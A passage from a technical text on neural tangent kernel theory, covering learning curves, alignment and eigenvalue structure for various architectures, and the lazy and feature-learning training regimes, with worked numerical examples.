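In the three-group example, P splits its power equally between the top and bottom groups, and Q has all its power in the middle group. With no ridge and no noise, the formula gives the following results.

| Examples n | κ | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 0.01 | E₀ | Error on P | Error on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.36 | 0.424 | 0.069 | 0.007 | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.38 |
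| 100 | 0.342 | 0.745 | 0.226 | 0.028 | 2.55 | 1.28 | 1.52 |
| 150 | 0.100 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 3.61 | 1.51 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.972 | 0.774 | 0.255 | 5.09 | 1.42 | 0.26 |
| 250 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.576 | 7.93 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

P has the lower error at n = 100, as expected from its higher alignment. The order switches at about n = 117, and at n = 200 Q's error is less than a fifth of P's, as expected from Q's smaller kernel norm.

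E₀ is the same for both targets, so at any n and δ, which one has the lower error depends only on κ. P has the lower error when κ is above about 0.22, and Q does when it is below. κ is high when there are few examples or the ridge is large. With n = 200 and a ridge of about 81, κ is 0.65 and the errors are 0.70 for P and 0.93 for Q, so P does better again. That ridge is close to the best one for P, while Q does best with no ridge.

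Stopping training early has much the same effect as a ridge. Simon and colleagues draw on an earlier proof of this similarity and match a ridge of δ to a training time of n/δ. The ridge of 81 then corresponds to t ≈ 2.5, which agrees with the training curves, where P's error stays below Q's until t is just under 4.

Simon and colleagues distinguish two regimes when the eigenvalues fall as a power law. When training is short, κ is close to δ/n, the inverse of the training time, and extra examples barely reduce the error unless training also lasts longer. When training is long, κ is close to its value at δ = 0, and only extra examples help. Across a range of ridges, their predictions closely matched the error of kernel ridge regression on separating MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9.

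### When one target is easier at every sample size

P and Q can swap places because their cumulative power curves cross. Canatar and colleagues proved from the formula that no swap can occur if one curve is higher at every ρ.

When the curves cross, which target has the lower error depends on the spacing of the errors on single eigenfunctions, E₀(1 − Lᵢ)². At n = 100, these errors are 0.17, 1.52 and 2.40 for the top, middle and bottom groups. The middle error is closer to the bottom error than to the top one, so a target with its power split equally between the top and bottom groups has a lower error than one with all its power in the middle group. At n = 200, the errors are 0.004, 0.26 and 2.83, and P is much harder to learn because half its power is in the bottom group.

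The theorem only compares targets under the same kernel. Changing the kernel changes both the eigenvalues and the cumulative power curve, and Canatar and colleagues warn that comparing two kernels on the same target requires considering both.

### Why error can rise with more data

Neither P nor Q has label noise, and always predicting zero would give an error of 1 on both. Kernel regression does worse than that on P for most of the range in the table, and its error peaks at about 1.54 near n = 170. Its error on Q peaks at about 1.56 near n = 90.

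The cause is variance, which makes up 72% of the error at n = 150. More examples always reduce the bias, the part of the error that remains after averaging the predictions over training sets. But half of P's power is in modes that the regression has barely learned, and until it learns them, that half acts as noise. The regression fits this noise exactly at the training points by combining all the modes, and these combinations are wrong elsewhere.

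Simon and colleagues showed that, at δ = 0, the error on a single eigenfunction rises with the first training examples if its eigenvalue is below Σλᵢ²/(2Σλᵢ). Without noise, summing over the modes of a general target gives the same condition for its alignment per unit of power, A(f)/‖f‖². Alignment therefore determines how the learning curve starts, just as it determines how fast the loss begins to fall in training. In the example, the threshold is 0.455. The error on Q, whose alignment is 0.1, rises immediately, while the error on P, whose alignment is 0.505, falls by less than 1% before rising.

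Label noise causes a sharper peak. The simplest case has N modes with equal eigenvalues and no ridge. Each learnability is then n/N, and for a target of power 1 the error is

E = (1 − n/N) + σ²/(1 − n/N) for n below N.

With N = 100 and σ² = 0.1, the error is 0.70 at n = 50, 1.10 at n = 90 and about 10 at n = 99. It peaks at n = N, where the regression has just enough freedom to fit every label, including the noise. With more examples, the regression can no longer fit every label, the noise begins to average out, and the error falls to 0.2 at n = 200. This shape is often called double descent, although that name usually describes error plotted against the number of parameters.

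A suitable ridge removes the peak. If the equal eigenvalues are each 1/N, Canatar and colleagues found that the best ridge is δ = σ² at every n. In the example, this ridge cuts the error at n = 99 from about 10 to 0.37.

When a kernel's eigenvalues fall into several well-separated groups, the learning curve can have a peak for each group. Sollich showed this for inputs made of d binary values. The curve has a plateau after each group, and a peak can come before the plateau if the ridge is small compared with the actual noise and the power still unlearned. With d = 10, simulated curves had up to three peaks, and the formula described them well.

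Smoothly decaying spectra are much less prone to this. If λᵢ falls as i^(−α), with α above 1 and no ridge, κ falls as n^(−α) and E₀ settles at α. For α = 2, the noise contributes twice its variance to the test error, regardless of the number of examples. Lavie and colleagues call such overfitting tempered, meaning that the prediction is roughly right everywhere but clearly worse for having fitted the noise. They call overfitting at a double-descent peak catastrophic, because the prediction fits the training data but is wrong everywhere else.

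### Predicted and measured curves on handwritten digits

For real data, nobody knows the eigenfunctions. Canatar and colleagues approximated them by diagonalising the kernel matrix of a whole dataset, test images included, then projected the labels onto the resulting eigenvectors to get their coefficients. They compared the formula's predictions with the measured test error of kernel regression on random training subsets.

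One such test, from 2020, compared MNIST digit pairs. The eigenvalues were similar, but the cumulative power rose faster for 0s and 1s than for 8s and 9s. The measured test error also fell faster for 0s and 1s, and over 50 trials both learning curves agreed closely with the predicted ones.

Because the eigenvalues are nearly equal, κ and E₀ are also nearly equal at each n. The difference between the two predicted curves must therefore come almost entirely from the coefficients. This strongly supports the claim that alignment, meaning the full list of coefficients, determines the error of kernel regression. The difference was also visible when Canatar and colleagues plotted the images along the top two eigenvectors. The 0s and 1s formed clearly separate clusters, while the 8s and 9s were much harder to tell apart.

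They repeated the comparison with a Gaussian kernel on all of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The eigenvalues were again similar, but the cumulative power differed greatly, and the formula predicted both learning curves. When they added label noise of variance 0.5, the error on both datasets rose to a peak and then fell. The bias kept falling, so the peak came from the variance alone, as the theory predicts.

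Simon and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wei, Hu and Steinhardt that tested closely related equations on CIFAR-100 with more realistic kernels, computed from residual networks, and found excellent agreement with kernel regression.

### Estimating test error from the training data alone

Diagonalising the full dataset is useful for testing the theory, but it is an odd way to make a forecast. It needs the labels of the test examples, and anyone who has those can simply measure the test error. Jacot and colleagues found an estimator that needs only the n training examples:

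estimated test error = n yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²y / (trace of (K + δI)⁻¹)².

It follows from two approximations. In the same theory that gives the test error, the expected training error is

training error ≈ (δ/(nκ))² × test error.

This ratio does not depend on the target, so if we know κ, we can convert the training error into an estimate of the test error. We can estimate κ from the training data too, because 1/κ is approximately the trace of (K + δI)⁻¹. When we combine the two, the factors of δ cancel, so the resulting estimator still works at δ = 0, where the training error is zero and therefore uninformative. The estimator is algebraically identical to generalised cross-validation, which statisticians have used since the 1970s to choose a ridge.

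In the two-input example from the discussion of training speed, the kernel matrix has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. With no ridge, the estimated test error is 0.01 when both labels are 1, and 3.61 when they are 1 and −1. Two examples are far too few for an accurate estimate, but the second estimate is rightly higher, since similar inputs with opposite labels suggest a target that the kernel will predict badly. For coin-toss labels, the estimate averages at least 1 for any kernel matrix. Always predicting zero also gives an error of 1, so on average the estimate does not make random labels look learnable.

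In 2020 Jacot and colleagues tested this estimate of test error on 2,000 MNIST images of 7s and 9s and on 1,000 examples from Higgs, a particle-physics classification dataset. They used three standard kernels, none of them an NTK, with a range of length scales and ridges. The estimates closely followed the error on 1,000 other examples. With only 100 or 500 MNIST images, individual estimates varied more but were right on average.

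They also compared ways of choosing the length scale and ridge, using 200 MNIST images. Their estimator and four-fold cross-validation both found the settings with the lowest test error, while a likelihood criterion selected ridges that were too large. They argue that classical kernel alignment is unsuitable for this because it is insensitive to small eigenvalues and does not depend on the ridge. For example, the alignment scores of P and Q are the same at every n and δ, but which target has the lower error depends on both.

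The estimator applies only to the current number of examples. Predicting how much the error would fall with ten times as much data still requires the eigenvalues and coefficients, including those of modes that the current sample is too small to resolve.

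## Which functions the initial kernel favours

The error formula requires known eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, which depend on the architecture and the input distribution. For some combinations of the two, researchers can derive them without diagonalising a kernel matrix, and so determine in advance which kinds of target a network's initial kernel is aligned with.

### Fully connected networks and polynomial degree

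A fully connected network starts with first-layer weights drawn from a distribution that is the same in every direction. Rotating all the inputs has the same effect as rotating these weights, which leaves their distribution unchanged. At infinite width, K₀(x, x′) therefore stays the same when both inputs are rotated in the same way. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) points out that this holds at any depth if the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and a variance that depends only on the layer.

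If the inputs are also spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, symmetry alone determines the eigenfunctions. They are the spherical harmonics, which generalise the sines and cosines on the circle. Each is a polynomial of some degree k. For example, x₁ has degree 1 and x₁x₂ has degree 2. All harmonics of the same degree have the same eigenvalue, because rotations turn them into one another. For instance, rotating x₁x₂ by 45 degrees gives (x₁² − x₂²)/2.

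There are about dᵏ/k! independent harmonics of degree k when d is large. For d = 100, there are 100 of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3. The cubic harmonics are all equally learnable, so the conservation law of Simon and colleagues implies that, with 10,000 examples, the expected error on any one of them is at least 89% of its power. Kernel regression can learn a cubic harmonic only once the number of examples is comparable to the number of cubic harmonics, which grows as d³. In general, learning a harmonic of degree k takes about dᵏ examples.

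The number of harmonics at each degree also limits their eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to the average of K₀(x, x), so if N functions share an eigenvalue, it can be at most 1/N of that total. At degree k, this bound is of order d⁻ᵏ. Canatar and colleagues used this scaling to show that kernel regression learns in stages. When n is comparable to the number of degree-k harmonics, the regression has already learned the lower degrees but almost nothing of the higher ones. In their 2020 simulations with a Gaussian kernel and 100-dimensional inputs, the error closely followed the predicted stages.

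Ghorbani and colleagues proved a stronger version of the lower limit. If d is large and n is well below d^(ℓ+1) for some whole number ℓ, no weighted sum of the n functions K₀(x, xⱼ) can capture any noticeable part of the target above degree ℓ, even if the weights are chosen with full knowledge of the target. If n is also well above d^ℓ, kernel ridge regression with a small enough ridge learns essentially all of the target up to degree ℓ.

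For d-dimensional input vectors of length √d, the target x₁³ − 3x₁ is almost a pure cubic harmonic, so kernel regression needs close to d³ examples to learn it, even though it depends on only one coordinate. Rotating the input vectors turns the target into the same cubic along another direction, and the kernel has the same eigenvalue for all these cubics.

Network width imposes a similar limit. With unlimited data and a width between d and d², the linear approximation of a two-layer network can fit polynomials only up to degree 2. Ghorbani and colleagues simulated this in 2019 with d = 30 and d = 50. When the target was a sum of terms xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ, the approximation did no better than always predicting zero. They also built a two-layer network in which each hidden unit depended on a single input coordinate, and its error was much lower. Because they used their knowledge of the target to build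 it, the result shows that such a network can represent the function, but not that training would find it.

### Activation, biases and depth

Symmetry determines the eigenfunctions and how many there are of each degree, but the eigenvalue for each degree depends on the network. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, worked out how the eigenvalues behave for a two-layer ReLU network without biases, with both layers trained. As on the circle, the eigenvalues are zero for every odd degree from 3 upwards. For large even degrees k, they fall as k⁻ᵈ, which matches the 1/k² decay on the circle when d = 2.

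The odd degrees above one are missing because ReLU, max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, is the sum of a linear function and an even one. Without biases, the network's output is therefore also a linear function of x plus an even one. The gradients that make up the kernel have the same form, so this kernel cannot learn x₁³ − 3x₁ from any number of examples.

Biases let a two-layer network learn odd functions such as the cubic x₁³. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) notes that a network with biases is equivalent to one without them whose input has an extra coordinate fixed at some constant c. The product c·x₁³ is odd in x but even in the enlarged input, because changing the sign of all four factors leaves it unchanged. *On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model* (2022) proves that a two-layer network's eigenvalues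 decay at the same rate at high degrees whatever the size of the bias, provided it is nonzero, and that a three-layer network's eigenvalues decay no faster than that even without biases. Experiments in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) had already suggested that deeper networks do not need biases to learn odd frequencies.

The eigenvalues also depend on which layers train. Bietti and Mairal showed that they fall faster if only the last layer trains, at least as fast as k^−(d+2). On the circle, they fall as 1/k⁴ instead of 1/k², so a wave of frequency 10 takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as one of frequency 1, compared with about 100 times when both layers train. The faster decay has the advantage of giving smoother functions. For the last-layer kernel, a function of norm 1 can change between two inputs of length 1 by at most the distance between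 them. The full NTK has no such limit, and the change can be proportional to the square root of the distance when the distance is small.

Canatar and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of ReLU NTKs at several depths and found that depth flattens the spectrum, giving higher degrees a larger share of the total. Small eigenvalues act as an extra ridge, so the low degrees are regularised more in deeper networks. But depth does not change the number of harmonics, so learning degree k still takes about dᵏ examples.

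### The parity bound

Symmetry also largely solves the case where inputs are d bits, each 1 or −1. The eigenfunctions of a fully connected network's kernel are then the 2ᵈ parities, each the product of the bits in some subset, and the eigenvalue depends only on the subset's size. The earlier counting argument applies to a parity of 3 bits out of 21. There are 1,330 such parities, all equally learnable, so kernel regression needs on the order of 1,330 examples. But there is only one parity of all 21 bits, so the same argument gives no useful limit on the number of examples needed to learn it.

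Simon and colleagues solved this problem by comparing different subset sizes. They relied on Yang and Salman's proof, in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019), that the eigenvalue never increases with the number of bits among parities of an odd number of bits. The same is true among parities of an even number.

The kernel is a sum of powers of x·x′/d with nonnegative coefficients, so it is enough to check each power t separately. Each bit squares to 1, so repeated bits cancel when (x·x′/d)ᵗ is multiplied out. The eigenvalue of a parity is the probability that t random picks from the d bits include every bit in its subset an odd number of times and every other bit an even number of times. Adding two more bits to the subset never raises this probability.

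For odd d, the bound on the full parity now takes four steps:

1. There are 2^(d−1) parities with an odd number of bits, including the full parity.
2. The full parity has the smallest eigenvalue of these, so it has the smallest learnability.
3. The learnabilities add up to at most n, so the smallest is at most n/2^(d−1).
4. The expected error on a target of power 1 and learnability L is at least (1 − L)².

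Together these give

E ≥ (1 − n/2^(d−1))² for n below 2^(d−1).

With d = 21, 2^(d−1) is 1,048,576. After 100,000 examples the error is still at least 0.82. Reducing it to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs, and reducing it to 0.01 takes at least 943,719. Adding two bits to the input quadruples the number of examples needed.

The second step uses the formula Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), so the bound is not fully rigorous, though the other steps are exact. The bound applies to fully connected NTKs with any depth and activation, but not to networks whose kernel changes during training.

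### Inputs that vary more in some directions

Images are nothing like points spread evenly over a sphere. Most of their variation is along a few directions, such as overall brightness, and this changes which functions have large eigenvalues. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, proposed an approximation for this case, which they call the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution.)

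The ansatz needs only the covariance of the inputs and a few numbers from the kernel. Shift the inputs to have mean zero, and let γ₁, γ₂, … be their variances along the principal directions, in decreasing order. Let zᵢ be the coordinate along direction i, rescaled to have variance 1. On a sphere whose radius is the typical length of an input, the kernel can be expanded as

K₀(x, x′) = Σ c_ℓ (x·x′)^ℓ / ℓ!,

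with one coefficient c_ℓ for each degree ℓ. According to the ansatz, each eigenfunction is approximately a product of Hermite polynomials in the zᵢ. The first few of these, up to scaling, are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. If the product has degree αᵢ in zᵢ and total degree ℓ, its eigenvalue is approximately

λ = c_ℓ γ₁^α₁ γ₂^α₂ ⋯.

Each additional degree in a direction multiplies the eigenvalue by the variance in that direction. The reason is easiest to see with a single Gaussian input x of variance γ, where the kernel is an inner product of the features 1, x, x² and so on, each multiplied by a constant. If these constants shrink fast enough, each feature contributes much less than the one before, so the first eigenfunction is nearly constant and the second is nearly proportional to x. The third is close to x² − γ, where subtracting γ makes the average product with the constant zero. Repeating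 this process for higher powers gives the Hermite polynomials. Karkada and colleagues proved that the ansatz becomes exact for Gaussian data in the limit of a very wide Gaussian kernel, and in the limit where the kernel depends only on x·x′ and its coefficients c_ℓ fall very fast.

A two-dimensional example uses Gaussian inputs with variances γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.05, and a Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/20), for which each c_ℓ is a tenth of the previous one. The exact eigenvalues are known in this case, so the table shows them alongside the approximate ones, all relative to the eigenvalue of the constant function.

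| Eigenfunction | Degree | Ansatz | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.084 |
| z₁² − 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.0070 |
| z₂ | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| z₁³ − 3z₁ | 3 | 0.001 | 0.00059 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.00042 |
| z₂² − 1 | 2 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

The quadratic in the high-variance direction has a larger eigenvalue than the linear function in the low-variance direction, so kernel regression learns it from fewer examples. According to the ansatz, this happens whenever c₂γ₁² is greater than c₁γ₂, which here means γ₂ is less than a tenth of γ₁. Degree alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty when the variances are very unequal. If they were equal, both linear functions would have larger eigenvalues than every quadratic.

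The architecture affects the kernel through the coefficients c_ℓ. For a two-layer ReLU NTK, c₃ is proportional to a(5 − 2a²)/(1 − a²)^(5/2), where a is the fraction of the variance of a hidden unit's input that comes from the biases. Without biases, a is zero and so is c₃, which is consistent with the missing odd degrees on the sphere.

### Predicted learning curves for images

Karkada and colleagues found that the ansatz closely matched numerically computed eigenvalues and eigenfunctions for a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), a Laplace kernel on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a ReLU NTK on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

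They then put the predicted eigenvalues into the formula for test error. To find the target's coefficients, they projected 80,000 labels onto 30,000 Hermite polynomials. These polynomials overlap slightly on real images, so the researchers first removed the overlaps, starting from the lowest degrees. Canatar and colleagues had to diagonalise a large kernel matrix to make such predictions. The ansatz avoids this step, and the same coefficients work for every rotation-invariant kernel.

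The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones for single Hermite polynomials and for real two-class labels, such as vehicles versus animals in CIFAR-5m or even versus odd digits in SVHN. For polynomials on ImageNet, the theory also predicted how many examples kernel regression needs to halve the error, whereas the dᵏ rule gives only the rate at which that number grows. But the tests on real labels used Gaussian and Laplace kernels, and the learning curves for the ReLU NTK used synthetic targets, so the evidence for NTKs on real labels is less direct.

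Accounting for the unequal variances makes a large difference. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and there are about 4.7 million independent quadratic functions of them. But the effective dimension of CIFAR-5m, defined as (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², is only about 9. A quadratic in the leading directions is therefore much easier to learn than the dᵏ rule implies, while one in the low-variance directions may be harder.

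Karkada and colleagues also looked for cases where the ansatz fails, and found three causes:

- The kernel is too narrow. Each c_ℓγ₁^ℓ must be much smaller than the one before. On synthetic data with a top variance of about 0.83, the ansatz broke down when the width of the Gaussian kernel fell to about 1. The equivalent condition for a ReLU NTK is that the biases have a much larger variance than the weights, and the ImageNet test used a ratio of three to one.
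- The effective dimension is too low. The ansatz ignores how the kernel depends on the lengths of the inputs, which is safe only if those lengths are similar. Gaussian kernels are smooth enough to work anyway, but Laplace kernels need an effective dimension of about 20, and ReLU NTKs are particularly sensitive. For the NTK tests, Karkada and colleagues partly evened out the variances and rescaled every image to the same length. On ImageNet, this gave an effective dimension of about 40.
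- The data are too far from Gaussian. Agreement got steadily worse from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, to MNIST, to a table of mushroom characteristics. Unusually for a theory of learning, this one does better on complicated datasets than on simple ones.

The first two conditions limit how far the results apply to ordinary networks, which rarely have such large biases or such carefully prepared inputs. The ansatz also does not cover convolutional networks, because their kernels are not rotation-invariant.

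### Convolution and locality

A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every patch of an image. Bietti and Mairal derived the NTK of such networks for any patch shape and pooling (averaging over neighbouring positions). In the simplest case, with one hidden layer and no pooling, the kernel compares the patch at each position in x with the patch at the same position in x′ and sums the results. Regression with this kernel can only produce sums of functions that each depend on a single patch. If the pixels are independent, the product of two pixels too far apart to share a patch has an eigenvalue of zero.

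On a ring of 1,000 pixels, suppose the target is the sum of the products of all neighbouring pairs. There are 499,500 products of two different pixels, and a fully connected kernel gives them all the same eigenvalue. A convolutional kernel with patches nine pixels wide covers only the 8,000 pairs that are at most eight pixels apart. If the network also pools over all positions, it can only learn functions that do not change when the image shifts around the ring. This leaves eight combinations of these products, one for each distance, and the target is the combination for distance one.

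These are counts of functions, not training examples, and the number of examples needed also depends on the eigenvalues. But total learnability is fixed, so a kernel that excludes most quadratic functions has more of it available for the remaining functions. The kernel then cannot learn some targets, including the product of two distant pixels and anything that depends on absolute position. Additional layers relax the restriction on distant pixels by combining neighbouring patches into larger ones.

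Bietti and Mairal also proved that slightly shifting or distorting an image changes the convolutional kernel's features only a little. Functions with a small kernel norm therefore change little too, which suits image recognition because slightly shifting an object in an image doesn't change its correct label.

### Directional preferences

Convolution even affects which linear functions are easy to learn. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues calculated the alignment of a linear target u·x, where u is a vector of length 1 and the inputs are standard Gaussian:

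A(u·x) = ‖Ju‖².

J is a matrix with a row for each weight and a column for each input coordinate. Each entry is the second derivative of the starting output f₀ with respect to that weight and that coordinate, averaged over x. For Gaussian inputs, the average of (u·x)g(x) equals the average slope of g in the direction u. Applying this to every component of ∇f₀ shows that the average of (u·x)∇f₀(x) is Ju, so the gradient formula for alignment, A(f) = ‖average of f(x)∇f₀(x)‖², gives A(u·x) = ‖Ju‖².

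For an infinitely wide fully connected network, ‖Ju‖ is the same for every u. By contrast, the output of a network that pools over all positions on a ring does not change when the image shifts, so u and any shifted copy of u must give the same Ju. Because Ju is linear in u, it can depend only on the average of u's entries. Mean brightness therefore generally has positive alignment, while the difference in brightness between the left and right halves of the image has an alignment of exactly zero. Practical convolutional networks have image borders and pool only gradually, so they are not perfectly shift-invariant and their alignments differ less sharply.

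The singular vectors of J, in order of decreasing singular value, rank the input directions from most to least aligned. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used these directions to build the flat-boundary tasks on which convolutional networks did better when alignment was higher. Each task labels an input x by the sign of v·x for one direction v. The formula describes the linear function v·x, not its sign, so these tasks tested only the ranking.

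### Fourier features for high frequencies

Changing the inputs can shift alignment as much as changing the architecture. Some networks in computer graphics store an image by learning a function from a pixel's coordinates to its colour. Fine detail in the image means high frequencies in this function, which have tiny eigenvalues under an ordinary fully connected NTK, so the result is blurry. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, solved this by replacing each coordinate v with a list of waves before it enters the network:

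a₁cos(2πb₁v), a₁sin(2πb₁v), a₂cos(2πb₂v), a₂sin(2πb₂v), ….

The inner product of two such lists is Σ aⱼ² cos(2πbⱼ(v − v′)), which depends only on the difference between the coordinates. All the lists have the same norm, so the network's kernel also depends only on this difference. If the frequencies bⱼ are whole numbers, the kernel's eigenfunctions on the interval from 0 to 1 are sines and cosines, and the amplitudes aⱼ control how fast the eigenvalues fall with frequency.

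Tancik and colleagues trained four-layer ReLU networks on 32 evenly spaced points from a random one-dimensional signal and measured the error at 224 points in between. They mapped the inputs to Fourier features with frequencies bⱼ = j and amplitudes aⱼ = 1/jᵖ, so a smaller p gives more weight to high frequencies. Training error fell faster with smaller p. Test error was lowest at p = 1 and rose for smaller values. Calculations with the fixed initial kernel predicted both results accurately.

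Giving high frequencies too much weight increases test error because of aliasing. At 32 evenly spaced points, a cosine of frequency 29 has the same values as one of frequency 3, so both fit the training data equally well. If these are the only two candidates, kernel regression with no ridge splits the signal between them in proportion to their eigenvalues. When the true signal has frequency 3 and the eigenvalues are equal, half of the fitted amplitude goes to frequency 29, and the test error is 50% of the signal's power. If frequency 29 has a tenth of frequency 3's eigenvalue, the test error falls to 1.7%. The best weighting therefore depends on the target, and a signal of frequency 29 would need the opposite one.

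With several input dimensions there are too many frequencies to include them all, so Tancik and colleagues drew them at random. They found that the spread of the distribution mattered much more than its shape. This is consistent with a calculation for a one-dimensional toy model in *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks* (2020), where a larger spread gives eigenfunctions of higher frequency and narrower gaps between the eigenvalues.

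## When training keeps the initial kernel and when it does not

A fully connected kernel's bias toward low-degree functions, or a convolutional kernel's bias toward functions of nearby pixels, predicts test error only if training leaves the kernel mostly unchanged. How much the kernel changes depends on how far the weights have to move to fit the labels and how quickly the network's gradients change as they move. Width affects both, but other factors matter too.

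### How far the weights have to move

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave a simple test for whether a network will behave like its linear approximation throughout training. They called such training lazy. Write ‖∇f₀‖ for the largest change in the training outputs that a unit move of the weights can produce, to first order, and ‖∇²f₀‖ for how fast the gradients themselves change as the weights move. The test then follows from a rough calculation:

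1. The outputs have to change by ‖y − f₀‖, so the weights have to move a distance of at least about ‖y − f₀‖/‖∇f₀‖.
2. Over that distance, the gradients change by up to ‖∇²f₀‖ times the distance.
3. Dividing by ‖∇f₀‖ gives the relative change in the gradients,

R = ‖y − f₀‖ × ‖∇²f₀‖ / ‖∇f₀‖².

If R is much smaller than 1, the network can fit the labels before its gradients change noticeably, so the kernel stays close to K₀. Chizat and colleagues derived the same ratio by comparing the relative fall in the loss with the relative change in the gradients after one small gradient step. A small R is sufficient but not necessary for lazy training.

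Step 1 assumes the most favourable case, in which the labels lie along the kernel's top eigenvector. For other labels, the parameters of the linear approximation have to move a distance of √(yᵀK₀⁻¹y), which can be much further. In the earlier two-input example, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, they have to move 4.4 times as far to fit opposite labels as to fit equal ones. Poorly aligned labels therefore tend to make the linear approximation less accurate, as well as being harder for the kernel to learn. Chizat and colleagues' theorem for squared loss accounts for this through training time. After the equivalent of N gradient steps, the gap between the network and its linear approximation, as a fraction of the initial error, is at most N² times a version of R, and poorly aligned labels need a larger N.

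### Output scale and its equivalents

Now multiply the network's output by a constant s. The gradients and their rate of change both grow by a factor of s, so the ratio becomes

R(s) = (1/s) × ‖y − s f₀‖ × ‖∇²f₀‖ / ‖∇f₀‖².

If the starting output f₀ is zero, R falls exactly as 1/s. When the output scale is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels, so almost any smooth model becomes lazy, whatever its width.

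If f₀ is not zero, the trick fails. As s grows, ‖y − s f₀‖/s approaches ‖f₀‖, so R levels off instead of going to zero, because training must now mostly undo a huge random starting output. This is why researchers train s(fₜ − f₀) instead of s fₜ. Subtracting f₀ doesn't change the gradients, so K₀ stays the same. Chizat and colleagues also used another method, which initialises hidden units in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so that their contributions to f₀ cancel.

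The kernel grows as s², which would speed up training by the same factor. Dividing the loss by s² removes this effect, so runs with different values of s take comparable time in the lazy regime.

Other choices amount to changing s:

- **Label scale.** For squared loss, (s fₜ − y)²/s² is the same as (fₜ − y/s)². Shrinking the labels by a factor of 100 is therefore identical to multiplying the output by 100, again with f₀ subtracted.
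- **Initial weight size.** In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^q. Doubling the starting weights of a four-layer network is equivalent to s = 16.
- **Learning rate.** With very small steps, a single learning rate for all the weights changes only the speed of training. Different rates for different layers do matter, because they change how much each layer contributes to the kernel and how far its weights move. Large steps can also carry a network out of the lazy regime, because the linear approximation holds only close to the start.

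Kumar and colleagues found that increasing the width, the initial weights or the output scale, or shrinking the labels, had equivalent effects on delayed generalisation, in which test error falls long after training error. They treat laziness, which controls how fast the kernel changes, separately from initial alignment. They note that some losses eventually break the linear approximation anyway. Cross-entropy does so because it keeps falling as outputs grow, even after every example is classified correctly.

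### Infinite width does not imply laziness

Very wide networks are not always lazy, meaning that they do not always keep roughly their initial kernel. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers only one scaling, and another gives an equally well-defined infinite-width limit in which the kernel changes during training.

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f₀(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ g(wⱼ·x),

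where g is the activation function and all the weights start as standard normal draws. This is the NTK parametrisation. One gradient step on an example (x₁, y₁) with learning rate η changes the incoming weights of unit j by

η (y₁ − f₀(x₁)) aⱼ g′(wⱼ·x₁) x₁ / √m.

Each unit's activation therefore changes by order 1/√m, or about 1% for a width of 10,000. The output still changes by order 1, because its change is a sum of m terms, each with one factor of 1/√m from the network's formula and another from the weight change. Each term also contains aⱼ², so the random signs of the outgoing weights have no effect and the terms add up instead of cancelling.

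Replacing the factor 1/√m in front of the sum with 1/m, and multiplying the learning rate by m, makes the changes in wⱼ and in the output of order 1 at any width. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) call their general version of this scaling the maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, because every layer changes as much as it can while the outputs stay bounded. For a two-layer network, it is equivalent to the older mean-field scaling.

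| | NTK parametrisation | Maximal-update parametrisation |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | 1/√m | 1/m |
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to m |
| Size of the starting output | order 1 | order 1/√m |
| Change in each hidden unit | order 1/√m | order 1 |
| Kernel during training as m grows | stays at its initial value | changes |

The maximal-update parametrisation in the second column is the NTK parametrisation in the first with the output multiplied by s = 1/√m. Its learning rate is larger because the loss is divided by s². In the two-layer network, R is of order 1/(s√m), so it tends to zero as the width m grows in the NTK parametrisation, where s = 1, and stays of order 1 in the maximal-update parametrisation.

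Yang and Hu studied a large family of scalings in which each layer's multiplier and starting variance, and the overall learning rate, are powers of the width m. They excluded scalings in which the activations or outputs blow up, and those in which the network's function never changes. They proved that each remaining scaling has an infinite-width limit in which either the last hidden layer's features change during training or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The features change by an amount of order m^(−r), where r is computed from the powers, so r = 0 gives feature learning and any positive r gives a fixed kernel.

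The proof covers fully connected networks with a tanh or smoothed ReLU activation, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. The limit on steps matters because, in a toy model Yang and Hu cite, a large learning rate takes the network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the width. Some condition on the activation is also needed, because a linear network with only its first layer trained has a fixed kernel even though its features change.

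With the default settings in the software library PyTorch, training approaches the kernel regime as the network's width m grows. The largest learning rate that keeps a wide network stable shrinks as 1/m, and at that rate the features stop changing in the infinite-width limit. Networks of ordinary width still learn features with these settings.

### Width and scale together

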